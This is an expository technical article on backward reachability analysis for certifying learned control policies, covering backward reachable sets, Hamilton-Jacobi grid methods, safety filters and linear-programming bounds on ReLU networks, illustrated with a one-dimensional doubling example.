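# Backward reachability analysis for certifying learned control policies over many steps

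## Backward reachable sets and what they certify

Backward reachability analysis is a method for proving that a controlled system stays out of danger. It starts from the states that the system must never enter, such as a collision, and works back through time to find every earlier state that can lead there. If the system starts in none of those earlier states, it cannot reach the danger within the period analysed. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes how control engineers have used the idea for aircraft landing, aerial refuelling and path planning for large groups of vehicles. More recent work extends it to systems controlled by a neural network. *BernBRS* (2026), one of the newest such methods, is designed to isolate the initial conditions that lead to catastrophic failure, so that any state outside them can count as safe.

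Deep networks now control many robots. In *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) note that such policies are hard to interpret and do badly in unfamiliar settings and under adversarial inputs. The usual alternative to backward reachability analysis is testing in simulation, which can expose faults but cannot prove there are none, because a system with continuous states has infinitely many possible runs and a tester sees only finitely many.

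### The closed loop

The state of a system at step t, written x(t), is the list of numbers that fixes its future apart from outside influences. For a car this might be position, heading and speed. The plant is the thing under control, without its controller. At each step a policy π reads the state and returns a control input u = π(x). The plant then moves to a new state, which depends on the old state, the input and a disturbance d. The disturbance stands for wind, friction or anything else that a designer can bound but not predict. Plant and policy together make up the closed loop:

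x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t)), d(t)), where d(t) lies in a known bounded set D.

Learned policies are mostly neural networks, and much of the work on verifying them concerns ReLU networks. A ReLU network is a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, adds a constant vector and, except in the last layer, replaces every negative entry with zero. This replacement, max(y, 0), is called the rectified linear unit (ReLU). It is piecewise linear and is the only nonlinear operation in the network, so the whole network is piecewise linear.

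The definition above includes a disturbance in the plant but assumes that the policy sees the true state, which slightly simplifies real loops. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) includes noise in both the sensor reading that the policy receives and the plant's motion, but omits both from its backward analysis.

A safety problem adds an unsafe set A, a set X₀ of permitted starting states, and a horizon of T steps. The question is whether any run that starts in X₀ enters A at any step from 0 to T.

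One dimension is enough to see how the pieces fit. Take the plant f(x, u) = 2x + u, which doubles its state at every step unless the input holds it back, and the policy π(x) = −max(x, 0), a network with a single ReLU neuron. With no disturbance the closed loop is

x(t+1) = 2x(t) − max(x(t), 0).

A positive state stays where it is, since 2x − x = x. A negative state doubles, because the policy returns zero there. Let the unsafe set be the interval [−8, −4].

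### Backward sets

The backward reachable set Pₖ contains the states from which the system, under this policy, may be in the unsafe set after exactly k steps. It has a recursive definition:

P₀ = A, and Pₖ = {x : f(x, π(x), d) ∈ Pₖ₋₁ for some d in D}.

Everett and colleagues use the same recursion, without the disturbance, and call the result a backprojection set.

In the example, a state x ≥ 0 never moves, so it is not in any Pₖ. A state x < 0 goes to 2x, so it enters [−8, −4] in one step exactly when x is in [−4, −2]. Halving the endpoints repeatedly gives [−2, −1] for two steps, [−1, −0.5] for three and [−0.5, −0.25] for four. In general, Pₖ = [−8/2ᵏ, −4/2ᵏ].

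The backward reachable tube contains the states from which the system may enter the unsafe set at any time within the horizon. Safety depends on the whole tube because a trajectory that enters the unsafe set at step two is unsafe even if it has left by step four. For a fixed policy, the tube is the union of P₀ to P_T. In the example, the tube over four steps is [−8, −0.25].

Two other sets often appear under similar names, but neither depends on the policy. The backreachable set contains the states from which *some* permitted input, perhaps one the policy would never choose, leads to the unsafe set. The unavoidable set contains the states from which *no* permitted input is guaranteed to avoid the unsafe set. Bansal and colleagues illustrate the unavoidable set with two aircraft that must stay at least five miles apart. They treat one aircraft's input as the control and the other's as the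 disturbance, so the set contains the positions from which the aircraft could come too close whatever the first pilot does.

Suppose the permitted inputs in the example run from −1 to 1. If we consider only states up to x = 1, where the policy respects that limit, the one-step sets are as follows.

| Set | Condition for a state x to belong | One-step set in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Unavoidable set | For every permitted u, some disturbance leads to A | [−3.5, −2.5] |
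| Backward reachable set of the policy | With u = π(x), some disturbance leads to A | [−4, −2] |
| Backreachable set | For some permitted u, some disturbance leads to A | [−4.5, −1.5] |

The nesting is no accident:

unavoidable set ⊆ backward reachable set of the policy ⊆ backreachable set.

When the policy returns only permitted inputs, its input can lead to danger if every permitted input can, and if its input can lead to danger, then some permitted input can. Applying this reasoning at each step, backward from the target, gives the inclusions for any number of steps.

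The three sets can differ widely. After two steps, the policy's set in the example is [−2, −1], while the unavoidable set is empty because from every state some pair of inputs keeps the system out of [−8, −4] at step two. Checking the initial set against the unavoidable set alone would therefore pass this policy even if the system could start in [−2, −1], from which the policy drives it into [−8, −4]. The unavoidable set shows whether a safe controller could exist, not whether this policy is safe. The backreachable set contains every state that is dangerous under the policy, so it can support a proof, but it also includes states from which the policy is safe.

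"Backward reachable" means different things in different papers. *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) uses "backward reachable tube" for the unavoidable tube, the states that will fail under the worst disturbance whatever the control. This is the standard usage in Hamilton-Jacobi work, which represents the tube as the set of states where a value function is zero or negative. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, use "backward reachable set" for the states that lead to the target under the particular network. Definitions also differ in whether the control or the disturbance is chosen first. Wetzlinger and Althoff (2023), in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation*, fix the control first and choose the disturbance in response, and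 they include the quantifiers in the names of their sets to prevent confusion.

When the control can be chosen freely, the unavoidable tube can be larger than the union of the unavoidable sets for each separate time, as Mitchell showed in *Comparing Forward and Backward Reachability as Tools for Safety Analysis*. For example, suppose a car must cross a patch of ice but can choose its speed. The driver can avoid being on the ice at any given moment by being short of it or already past it, but can't avoid crossing it at some point. A fixed policy leaves no such choice, so the tube equals the union.

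### The certificate

Exact sets are rarely available for a real network, so the proof uses over-approximations P̄ₖ that contain the true sets Pₖ. If none of P̄₀, P̄₁, …, P̄_T intersects X₀, then no run from X₀ is unsafe at any step up to T.

Suppose, for contradiction, that some run starts at x(0) in X₀ and has x(k) in A for some k ≤ T, so that x(k) lies in P₀. The disturbance at step k−1 took x(k−1) into P₀, so x(k−1) lies in P₁. The same reasoning puts x(k−2) in P₂, and so on back to x(0), which lies in Pₖ and therefore in P̄ₖ. But P̄ₖ and X₀ are disjoint, so no such run exists.

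The proof does not depend on how the sets are computed or on the network's internal structure. The difficulty is finding sets P̄ₖ that are guaranteed to contain the true sets but are small enough not to intersect X₀.

If X₀ = [−0.3, 1] in the example, it misses [−8, −4], [−4, −2], [−2, −1] and [−1, −0.5], so the certificate holds for three steps. It overlaps [−0.5, −0.25], so the certificate fails at the fourth step. The system can in fact become unsafe, since the run from −0.3 passes through −0.6, −1.2 and −2.4 and reaches −4.8, which is in the unsafe set. If the sets were over-approximations, an overlap would not prove that an unsafe run exists, because the overlapping states might lie outside the exact backward reachable set.

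The conclusion also depends on the model because, as Mitchell points out, safety analysis concerns a system only through its mathematical model. If the wind exceeds the bound in D, the proof no longer applies. A discrete-time model also does not cover what happens between steps, when a fast vehicle might clip the corner of an obstacle. An unsafe set alone does not limit earlier speeds, and a fast enough vehicle could have come from almost anywhere. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Katz and colleagues, 2022) therefore restricts the search to a region of realistic states and assumes that this region contains every possible predecessor. If a run could leave the region and come back, the reasoning from x(k) to x(0) would fail where the run was outside it.

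The most easily forgotten limitation is that a certificate covers only the steps within its horizon. From [−0.3, 1], the system is safe for three steps but can crash at the fourth. A longer certificate need not mean much more, since [−0.001, 1] passes for eleven steps and fails at the twelfth. Every negative start in the example down to −8 eventually reaches the unsafe set, because the tube keeps growing towards zero.

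In the example, no backward set contains a state at or above zero, so starts in [0.5, 1] are safe at every horizon. More generally, if extending the tube back one more step adds no new states, no later step will add any, and a certificate for that horizon also holds for all longer ones. Mitchell gives a case with free control in which this happens quickly. A point drifts right at unit speed toward an obstacle four units tall, and its controller can move it up or down at up to the same speed. The unavoidable tube is the obstacle plus a triangle in front of it, and it stops growing after two units of time, when the triangle is complete. According to *Recurrent Control Barrier Functions* (2025), when the horizon is unbounded, the states outside such a tube form the largest set within which some controller can keep the system safe indefinitely.

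No algorithm can decide, for every learned policy, whether the closed loop ever reaches a target set when the number of steps is unbounded. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) proves this by making the closed loop simulate a two-counter machine, a program that can add one to a counter, subtract one, or jump to another line if a counter is zero. The machine's state consists of the current line number and the values of the two counters. The paper constructs a ReLU network that takes these three numbers and computes their values after one instruction. The network's output is the plant's next state. If the target is the program's STOP line, the closed loop reaches it exactly when the program halts. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary two-counter machine halts, so none can decide reachability either.

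The construction uses only six hidden layers, whole-number weights and a single starting state. The result does not rule out proofs for particular policies, as [0.5, 1] shows, but it explains why most work settles for a fixed horizon. The problem is still hard with a fixed horizon. Even for one pass through a ReLU network, with linear constraints on input and output, deciding whether some permitted input gives an output in the target is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

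### Which way an approximation may err

The certificate requires over-approximations, which are computed sets that contain the true ones. An under-approximation lies inside the true set, so it can leave out unsafe starting states. If the fourth set of the example were computed as [−0.5, −0.31] instead of [−0.5, −0.25], the analysis would certify the initial set [−0.3, 1] for four steps and miss the run that ends at −4.8. An over-approximation can at worst raise a false alarm. If the third set were computed as [−1, −0.28] instead of [−1, −0.5], the analysis would fail to certify three steps that are safe.

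If [−8, −4] is a charging dock instead of a hazard, and we want to prove that the robot will reach it, the containment reverses. Every state in the computed set must lead to the dock, so the computed set must lie inside the true backward reachable set. The initial set must in turn lie inside the computed set.

When there are disturbances, Akinwande and colleagues distinguish states that *may* reach a target from states that *must*. A state may reach the target if at least one of its possible successors lies in it, and must reach the target if all of them do. If the example has a disturbance between −0.5 and 0.5, the states that may enter [−8, −4] in one step form the interval [−4.25, −1.75], and the states that must enter it form [−3.75, −2.25]. With no disturbance, each state has one successor and both intervals are [−4, −2]. To prove avoidance, a method over-approximates the may set, because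 one possible disturbance is enough to cause a crash. To prove arrival, it under-approximates the must set, because the robot has to arrive under every possible disturbance.

Much the same holds when the uncertainty comes from the analyst's own simplifications. Rober and colleagues replace the network by upper and lower bounds on its output. A state belongs to the over-approximation if *some* input between the bounds leads to the target, and to the under-approximation if *every* such input does. Everett and colleagues had published an algorithm the year before that computes only the under-approximation, which can show that a policy reaches a goal. Rober and colleagues pointed out that the under-approximation cannot guarantee safety, since it may omit states that do reach the target, and they built their methods around the over-approximation. BernBRS computes both, for networks that use Bernstein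 polynomials instead of ReLU as activation functions.

### Forward analysis

Most verification of learned policies uses forward analysis instead, which starts from X₀, computes the set of states the system can occupy after each step, and checks that none of these sets touches the unsafe set A. In the example, [−0.3, 1] grows to [−0.6, 1], [−1.2, 1], [−2.4, 1] and then [−4.8, 1], which overlaps A at step four.

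This result agrees with the backward one. Mitchell proved that, for a system whose only inputs are disturbances, the exact forward sets miss A precisely when the exact backward sets miss X₀. If the start changes to [−0.2, 1], the forward sets must be recomputed, but the backward sets stay the same and already show that this start is safe for four steps. Backward sets can be reused for any start as long as the unsafe set is fixed, and the reverse is true of forward sets. Everett and colleagues suggest choosing between the two methods according to whether the engineer knows the start or the unsafe set in advance, and which is likely to change.

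When the sets are approximate, forward and backward analysis can also give different results. Rober and colleagues describe a robot with an obstacle straight ahead, whose policy passes above it from some starting positions and below it from others. A forward method that encloses all possible positions in one convex shape must include both routes and therefore the obstacle between them, so it cannot prove the policy safe. The backward sets extend from the obstacle to places where the robot never starts, so the backward method can. A forward method that split the initial set into an upper and a lower part might well succeed too, so the example is an argument against single convex shapes as much as against forward analysis.

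When the controller is still free to choose its inputs, though, only the backward tube can be used to determine whether a safe control exists. Mitchell showed that the corresponding forward sets give no information about this. They are defined by fixing one control signal before choosing the starting state, whereas a real controller can respond to where it starts.

### Why a network does not simply run in reverse

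For a plant without inputs, backward reachability is often no harder than forward reachability, because you can reverse the sign of the equations of motion and start from the target. A neural network in the loop prevents this, as both Everett and colleagues and Rober and colleagues explain.

The ReLU function sends every negative number to zero. An output of zero could therefore have come from −1 or −1,000,000, so the set of possible inputs is unbounded. Weight matrices can also map different inputs to the same output. A layer that computes only the sum of two state variables gives the same result for (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1000, −999), so later layers receive identical values for all three. Such a matrix is singular, or has too low a rank, and has no inverse. An activation function that never flattens out, such as the "leaky" ReLU, which gives negative inputs a small slope, fixes the problem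 with zero but not the one with the matrices.

The closed loop can have a small, well-behaved backward set even when the network on its own does not. In the example, the policy outputs zero exactly when x ≤ 0, which is an unbounded set. The plant dynamics narrow this set, because with u = 0 the next state is 2x, which lies in [−8, −4] only if x lies in [−4, −2].

A method that required invertible networks would exclude most of the policies people train, although researchers have designed such networks. Everett and colleagues and Rober and colleagues instead begin with the backreachable set, which depends on the plant and the control limits but not on the network. A box around that set must contain the states of interest. Ordinary forward tools can bound the network's output over the box, and the method then discards the states that cannot reach the target under those bounds.

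## Hamilton-Jacobi reachability on a grid

In continuous time, backward analysis needs only forward evaluations of the policy's network, because the velocity at a state x depends on π(x). Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which works in this setting, assigns each state a number that measures how close a run from that state will come to danger. The backward reachable tube is the set of states whose number is zero or less. In *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005) proved that these numbers solve a particular partial differential equation, even for nonlinear systems with both a control and a disturbance.

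### The value function

The plant is now a differential equation, dx/dt = f(x, u, d), and the horizon is a length of time. A function g defines the unsafe set A as the set of states x where g(x) ≤ 0. Usually g is the signed distance to the edge of A, positive outside and negative inside. For a car that must stay out of a circle of radius R around the origin, g is the car's distance from the origin minus R.

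The cost of a run of length τ is the smallest value that g takes along it:

J = min over 0 ≤ s ≤ τ of g(x(s)).

J is zero or negative if the run entered A at any point, even if it later left, and positive otherwise.

Since J depends on the inputs, the theory treats them as moves in a game where a controller picks u to maximize J and an imaginary opponent picks d to minimize it. The value function V(τ, x) equals J when both play optimally from x with time τ remaining, and the tube for horizon τ is the set of states where V(τ, x) ≤ 0.

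The outcome can depend on what each player knows. Mitchell and colleagues let the opponent see the past and present control, but not the future control. This is slightly more information than a real disturbance could respond to. It can only enlarge the tube, which is conservative when the target is unsafe. The opponent may also change d abruptly at any time, which is pessimistic when d represents something that hardly varies, such as an uncertain mass.

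### The variational inequality

Suppose time τ remains and we look ahead by a short time δ. The smallest g along the whole run occurs either within the next δ or later. Within the next δ the state hardly moves, so g stays close to g(x). After that, the game continues from the new state with time τ − δ left. Therefore

V(τ, x) ≈ min{ g(x), max over u, min over d of V(τ − δ, x + δ f(x, u, d)) }.

For small δ, the value at the new state is about V − δ ∂V/∂τ + δ ∇V·f(x, u, d), where ∇V is the vector of slopes of V in each state variable. Only the last term depends on the inputs. The Hamiltonian is its rate under optimal play:

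H(x, p) = max over u, min over d of p·f(x, u, d), with p = ∇V.

Substituting this and subtracting V from both sides leaves 0 = min{ g − V, δ(H − ∂V/∂τ) }. The positive factor δ makes no difference to whether the minimum is zero, so we can drop it. Reversing the signs then gives the variational inequality

max{ ∂V/∂τ − H(x, ∇V), V − g } = 0, with V(0, x) = g(x).

The starting condition holds because, with no time left, the run consists of the present state alone.

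A maximum of zero means that neither term is positive and at least one is zero. Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *ConDR*, call V − g the obstacle branch and ∂V/∂τ − H the differential branch. The obstacle branch is never positive because the run includes the present moment, so the smallest g along it cannot exceed g(x). Where V = g, no later moment of the run is more dangerous than the present. Where V < g, a later moment is more dangerous, and the differential branch must be zero. This means that V at x with slightly more time equals V with the original time at the state the run reaches a moment later.

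V often has kinks where its slope jumps, so the equation has no solution in the ordinary sense. The theory instead uses the viscosity solution, a generalised solution that exists and is unique under mild conditions on f and g.

Mitchell and colleagues write the equation in an equivalent form, ∂V/∂τ = min{0, H}. The zero comes from an extra input they give the opponent in their proof, which can slow the motion or freeze it. Without this input, the controller could drive into A and out the other side before time ran out, and the final state would be outside A. The opponent prevents this by freezing the state once it enters A.

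### The standard tube and the policy's tube

The Hamiltonian above maximises over u, so it assumes the best possible controller. Its tube is the unavoidable one, which cannot certify a particular policy. To verify a policy π, put π(x) in place of the maximisation:

H_π(x, p) = min over d of p·f(x, π(x), d).

If π(x) is a permitted input, H_π can't exceed H, because H is the maximum over all permitted inputs, including π(x). As the horizon grows, a smaller Hamiltonian makes the value fall at least as fast, so the policy's value function V_π is nowhere above V. Every state with V ≤ 0 therefore also has V_π ≤ 0, so the policy's tube contains the unavoidable tube, as in discrete time. The policy's tube is usually larger, because a trained policy rarely makes the best escape from every state.

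The doubling example shows the size of this difference. Its continuous version is dx/dt = (ln 2)(x + u), which takes x to 2x + u when the input stays constant for one unit of time. The unsafe set [−8, −4] gives g(x) = |x + 6| − 2. Under the same policy as before, a negative state still doubles in every unit of time. A run that starts just below zero is closest to the unsafe set at its end, so V_π(τ, x) = 2^τ x + 4. This reaches zero at x = −4/2^τ, the same edge as in discrete time.

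The best controller would hold u = 1 instead. Any state above −1 then escapes to the right, while a state below −1 doubles its distance from −1 every unit of time. The edge of the unavoidable tube is therefore at −1 − 3/2^τ.

| Input in the Hamiltonian | Tube | Example, τ = 4, inputs from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| max over u | unavoidable | [−8, −1.1875] |
| u = π(x) | the policy's | [−8, −0.25] |
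| min over u | backreachable | [−8, 0.6875] |

Verifying a policy is in one way easier than the standard analysis, because it requires no optimisation over u. The solver needs only the policy's output at each grid point, whatever the network's architecture. But the theory requires the velocity to change gradually with the state. A ReLU network in a smooth plant meets this condition, but a policy that switches between a few discrete actions may not.

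### Overriding the policy

Engineers can also leave the policy unverified and guard it with a safety filter. The filter lets the policy act freely while the state is well outside the unavoidable tube. At the boundary it overrides the policy with the safest input,

u*(x) = the u that maximises min over d of ∇V·f(x, u, d),

which steers towards higher values of V. If the system starts outside the tube and V is exact, no permitted disturbance can then force it into A within the horizon. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, propose such filters for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and verbal instructions into robot movements. The guarantee holds however badly the model behaves.

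The certificate applies to the policy and override together. In the example, the unavoidable tube grows towards −1 as the horizon lengthens. The policy alone takes the run from −0.3 into the unsafe set, but a filter that applies u = 1 at −1 exactly cancels the drift, so the run stops at −1. A filter can also keep a system safe while preventing it from finishing its task, which the certificate does not address.

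A filter that used the four-unit tube and counted down the remaining time would not act until the state reached about −2.67. The state would then arrive at the edge of the unsafe set just as the horizon ended. A filter that has to work indefinitely needs a tube that has stopped growing.

The unavoidable tube can trigger a warning as well as an override. Mitchell and colleagues computed tubes for pairs of aircraft and checked them against about 1,600 cases from the air traffic centre that covers northern California and Nevada. The method detected every potential conflict and raised three false alarms.

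### Given controllers under state uncertainty

The standard game assumes that the controller knows the true state. A filter that relies on a camera does not, and optimising over controllers that see only an estimate is a different and harder game. With a fixed controller the problem is simpler, because the estimation error becomes one more input for the opponent. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, build a verification method on this observation. They assume that the estimate is x + e, where the error e lies within known bounds, and use the Hamiltonian

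H = min over d and e of ∇V·f(x, π(x + e), d).

For a simple controller, they solve this minimisation exactly. For a neural network, they first use α,β-CROWN, a program that computes guaranteed bounds on a network's output, to find a box containing every output the policy could give at x under any permitted error. They then minimise over the whole box. This can underestimate the true Hamiltonian but never overestimate it, so it can enlarge the tube but never shrink it.

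One of their two case studies is an aircraft that taxis at 5 m/s and must stay within 10 m of the runway's centreline. A network estimates its position and heading from camera images, and a short formula turns the estimates into a steering command. On a grid of 101 points in each of three dimensions, analysing 20 seconds of taxiing took at most two seconds on a graphics processor (GPU). The analysis certified the starting state for error bounds that covered up to 99.68% of the errors in a test set. The test images were simulated, and the proof does not cover errors larger than the bounds.

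In the other study, the policy itself is a neural network that drives a lunar rover in the dark among obstacles. The rover's position error can grow by 0.1 m per second and its heading error by 0.02 radians per second until it switches on its headlights. Lin and colleagues trained the network to imitate a model predictive controller, which plans ahead by optimisation at every step, and analysed both over horizons of up to five seconds. Bounding the network's outputs took about 30 minutes on a grid with 100 points in each of three state variables and in time. Solving for the value function then took about 20 seconds. The network's tubes were consistently larger than the controller's, partly because the imitation was imperfect and partly because the output bounds were loose.

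They also simulated the original controller 10,000 times from each grid state, with random estimation errors. The simulations missed many unsafe states that the Hamilton-Jacobi analysis found, because random errors rarely produce the worst-case combination that the minimisation searches for.

A simplified rover problem with one obstacle was used to compare the grid method with NNV 2.0, a tool that encloses reachable states in geometric shapes. Both methods analysed the same ReLU network, with two hidden layers of 128 neurons. NNV's tube had 1.9 times the volume of the Hamilton-Jacobi tube after half a second and 3.2 times the volume after 2.5 seconds. NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores, while the grid method took about 27 seconds on a GPU.

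The comparison makes the grid method look somewhat better than it is. Lin and colleagues describe their analysis as conservative but sound, which is true of their bound on the Hamiltonian. However, that bound does not cover the numerical error the grid solver adds, while NNV's larger sets are meant to enclose NNV's own approximation errors.

### What the grid costs

A solver stores V at every point of a grid over the state space, starting with V = g. At each time step it estimates the slopes of V from neighbouring points, evaluates the Hamiltonian, updates V and keeps the smaller of the old and new values. With 100 points per dimension, a three-dimensional problem has a million values, so one copy of V takes 4 megabytes at 4 bytes per value. Four dimensions take 400 megabytes, and six take about 4 terabytes. Control engineers call this exponential growth the curse of dimensionality.

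Computing time grows even faster. The scheme is stable only if nothing travels much further than one cell per time step, so a finer grid also needs shorter time steps. Halving the spacing multiplies the computing time by 16 in three dimensions and by 128 in six.

In 2005, Mitchell and colleagues could examine systems of up to three dimensions interactively, and found four or five dimensions slow but feasible. Bui, Giovanis and colleagues (2022) reached six in *OptimizedDP*, with more efficient use of memory. Their run took about a day on a desktop processor and used only 25 points per dimension, about 244 million in all. This grid is coarse, with points a metre apart over a range of 24 metres. In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024) also found six to be the most dimensions in practical use. Lin and Bansal (2022) consider grids impractical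 beyond five in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*. Their alternative, DeepReach, represents V with a neural network instead of a grid.

GPUs can solve small problems very quickly. Weekly and Bayen's solver computes a three-dimensional pursuit tube, with 51 points per dimension, in 9 milliseconds. A four-dimensional tube takes 16 milliseconds with 31 points per dimension and 0.22 seconds with 51. A robot could therefore recompute its tube as the wind or the obstacles change, instead of using one computed before the mission. Weekly and Bayen have not yet compared a filter that recomputes its tube with one that uses a precomputed tube in closed-loop tests.

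Their solver is 6 to 17.5 times faster than an existing GPU solver at the same precision, but the exponential growth remains; they write that "we only move the constants". In six dimensions, the work grows with the seventh power of the resolution, so a 17.5-fold speedup allows a grid about 1.5 times finer in the same time.

Decomposition reduces the exponent in the number of grid points by replacing one grid with several of lower dimension. *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems* (Chen, Herbert and colleagues, 2016) splits a system into parts that share some variables but whose motion can be computed separately. A car at constant speed has an east-west position, a north-south position and a heading. Each position changes according to the heading alone, so one part can contain the east-west position and the heading, and another the north-south position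 and the heading. With 100 points per dimension, two grids of 10,000 points replace one of a million.

If the obstacle is a square, the car is inside it when both positions lie in the forbidden range. A state is therefore certain to end in the square at a given time exactly when it belongs to the unavoidable sets of both parts, and intersecting those sets recovers the full set without further error. Tubes need extra conditions because both positions must be in range at the same moment. The method made it feasible to analyze a ten-dimensional quadrotor model. With disturbances, the results become slightly conservative. For linear systems, Bansal and colleagues describe other decompositions that give over-approximations.

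A learned policy usually removes the benefit of decomposition. If the network uses both position coordinates to steer, the heading depends on both, and neither part of the car model can be computed separately. An analyst can restore the separation by treating the steering as an unknown within bounds, but the tube then includes states from which the policy would avoid danger. Decomposition therefore helps more with designing filters than with verifying policies.

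### Convergence without a bound

A computed value function is an approximation and can be too high or too low. If a post 20 cm wide stands midway between two grid points half a metre apart, g is positive at both points, so the solver misses the post.

The Barles–Souganidis theorem gives conditions under which the approximation converges to the true solution as the grid becomes finer. It requires the scheme to be monotone, stable and consistent. A scheme is monotone if raising a stored value never lowers a computed one, stable if the values stay within fixed limits however fine the grid, and consistent if the discrete equation approaches the true one as the grid is refined. *Contract2Reach* (2026) applies the theorem to a new scheme. An older theorem by Crandall and Lions gives a convergence rate for monotone schemes. The error shrinks at least as fast as the square root of the time step,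 so making the step four times shorter halves the error bound.

These theorems describe the limit as the grid is refined, but a certificate has to hold on the grid actually used. If we knew that the computed V was within ε of the true V everywhere, the states with a computed value of ε or less would be a sound over-approximation of the reachable set. A convergence proof alone does not supply a usable ε. Monotone schemes are also at most first-order accurate, and solvers often use fifth-order schemes that are not monotone, so the evidence for those schemes comes from tests.

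Mitchell and colleagues checked their computed tube for two identical vehicles against about 240,000 points on the exact boundary. The largest error was about one grid cell, and the average was less than 3% of a cell. *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems* (2015) reports similar accuracy in four dimensions. But exact answers exist only for simple systems. Mitchell and colleagues also state that their schemes aim for accuracy and do not guarantee over-approximation, so "the error may be of either sign".

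Ordinary implementation choices can matter more than those tests suggest. With default settings, Weekly and Bayen's four-dimensional tube was 7.1 to 7.5% smaller than their reference solver's. That difference matters because the missing states may be unsafe. Nearly all of it came from how each program smooths the Hamiltonian and how it extends V beyond the edge of the grid. When both were matched, the tubes agreed to within 0.6%. Weekly and Bayen advise treating a thin band along the boundary as uncertain, though their reason is the lower-precision arithmetic that makes the solver fast.

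A grid can give sound results if the algorithm tracks whole cells instead of points. Tabbara, Badr and Sibai (2025), in *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems*, do this for discrete-time systems without disturbances. For each cell and input, they move the cell's centre forward one step and draw a box around the result. They use a known limit on how far one step can spread two states apart to make the box large enough to contain every state the cell could reach. The algorithm then assumes the worst value among the cells the box touches.

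This gives a lower bound on the value function at any resolution, and so an over-approximation of the unavoidable set. Where the bounds leave a cell undecided, the algorithm splits it and repeats the computation, which concentrates the work near the boundary. Tabbara and colleagues tested the method on five systems with up to five dimensions.

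## Over-approximation with linear and mixed-integer programs

A grid stores a value at every point of the state space, including the many points far from danger. *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Everett and How, 2022) instead encloses each backward reachable set in a single box, whose sides it finds by linear programming. A linear program minimises or maximises a linear expression subject to linear constraints, which standard solvers do quickly. The boxes are sound over-approximations, and the method only runs the network forwards.

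The method covers discrete-time plants of the form

x(t+1) = Fx(t) + Gu(t) + c,

with known matrices F and G, a known constant vector c and no disturbance. The unsafe set A must be a polytope, a bounded convex region with flat sides.

### From input limits to a box

The first round of programs ignores the network. For each state variable, one program finds the smallest value and another the largest value that the variable can take subject to

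Fx + Gu + c ∈ A, u ∈ U, x ∈ X,

where U contains the permitted inputs and X the realistic states. The answers are the sides of a box R̄. This box contains the backreachable set, and therefore also the policy's backward reachable set.

A forward tool then bounds the policy over R̄ by two affine functions (linear functions plus constants):

π_L(x) ≤ π(x) ≤ π_U(x) for every x in R̄.

The second round minimises and maximises each state variable again, with these bounds in place of the input limits:

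Fx + Gu + c ∈ A, π_L(x) ≤ u ≤ π_U(x), x ∈ R̄.

The answers are the sides of a smaller box, P̄₁.

P̄₁ is an over-approximation because it contains every realistic state x from which the policy drives the plant into A in one step. For any such x, the input π(x) is permitted, so x lies in R̄. The bounds hold everywhere in R̄, so x and π(x) satisfy every constraint of the second round. The smallest and largest values found in that round therefore enclose x.

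For longer horizons, the BReach-LP algorithm repeats the procedure with P̄₁ as the new target. A companion algorithm, ReBReach-LP, tightens the finished boxes in a second pass. In their longer paper, Rober and colleagues merge the two into HyBReach-LP, which accumulates less error over several steps because it requires each state to pass through all the later boxes on its way to A.

### How CROWN bounds a network

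The affine bounds come from CROWN, the algorithm on which the α,β-CROWN program builds. Suppose a ReLU neuron receives a number y between a and b. If b ≤ 0, its output is always zero, and if a ≥ 0, its output is always y. Either way the neuron is linear and needs no approximation. If a < 0 < b, the neuron is unstable: its graph has a kink, and CROWN encloses the graph between two straight lines,

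sy ≤ max(y, 0) ≤ b(y − a)/(b − a).

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph. The lower line passes through the origin, and any slope s from 0 to 1 is valid. The gap between the upper line and the graph is largest at the kink, where it equals −ab/(b − a). This gap is 4 when y ranges over [−8, 8] but only 0.5 when y ranges over [−1, 1]. Most improvements to the basic method narrow this range.

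In a deeper network, CROWN starts from the output, which is a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer. To bound the sum from below, it replaces each neuron by its lower line if the weight is positive and by its upper line if the weight is negative. The result is a linear expression in the previous layer's neurons, and CROWN repeats the replacement until only the state x remains. It finds each neuron's range, from a to b, by applying the same procedure to the layers before it. This substitution from output to input is unrelated to the backward time steps in reachability analysis.

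The doubling example, with plant 2x + u, policy −max(x, 0) and unsafe set [−8, −4], needs only one replacement. Suppose the realistic states are [−8, 8] and the permitted inputs run from −20 to 20. These limits are so loose that every realistic state has some input leading into the unsafe set, so R̄ is the whole of [−8, 8]. Over that range the upper line is 0.5x + 4. With s = 0, the policy's bounds are

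−0.5x − 4 ≤ u ≤ 0.

The next state therefore lies between 1.5x − 4 and 2x. It can fall in [−8, −4] only if 1.5x − 4 ≤ −4 and 2x ≥ −8, which gives the one-step set [−4, 0]. The exact set is [−4, −2]. The larger set includes the state 0, for instance, because the bounds allow an input of −4 there, but the policy returns zero and the system stays at 0.

| What the analysis assumes about the policy | Bounds on u | One-step set |
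|---|---|---|
| Input limits only | −20 ≤ u ≤ 20 | [−8, 8] |
| Its overall range on [−8, 8] | −8 ≤ u ≤ 0 | [−4, 2] |
| Affine bounds on [−8, 8] | −0.5x − 4 ≤ u ≤ 0 | [−4, 0] |
| Affine bounds on [−4, 0] | u = 0 | [−4, −2] (exact) |

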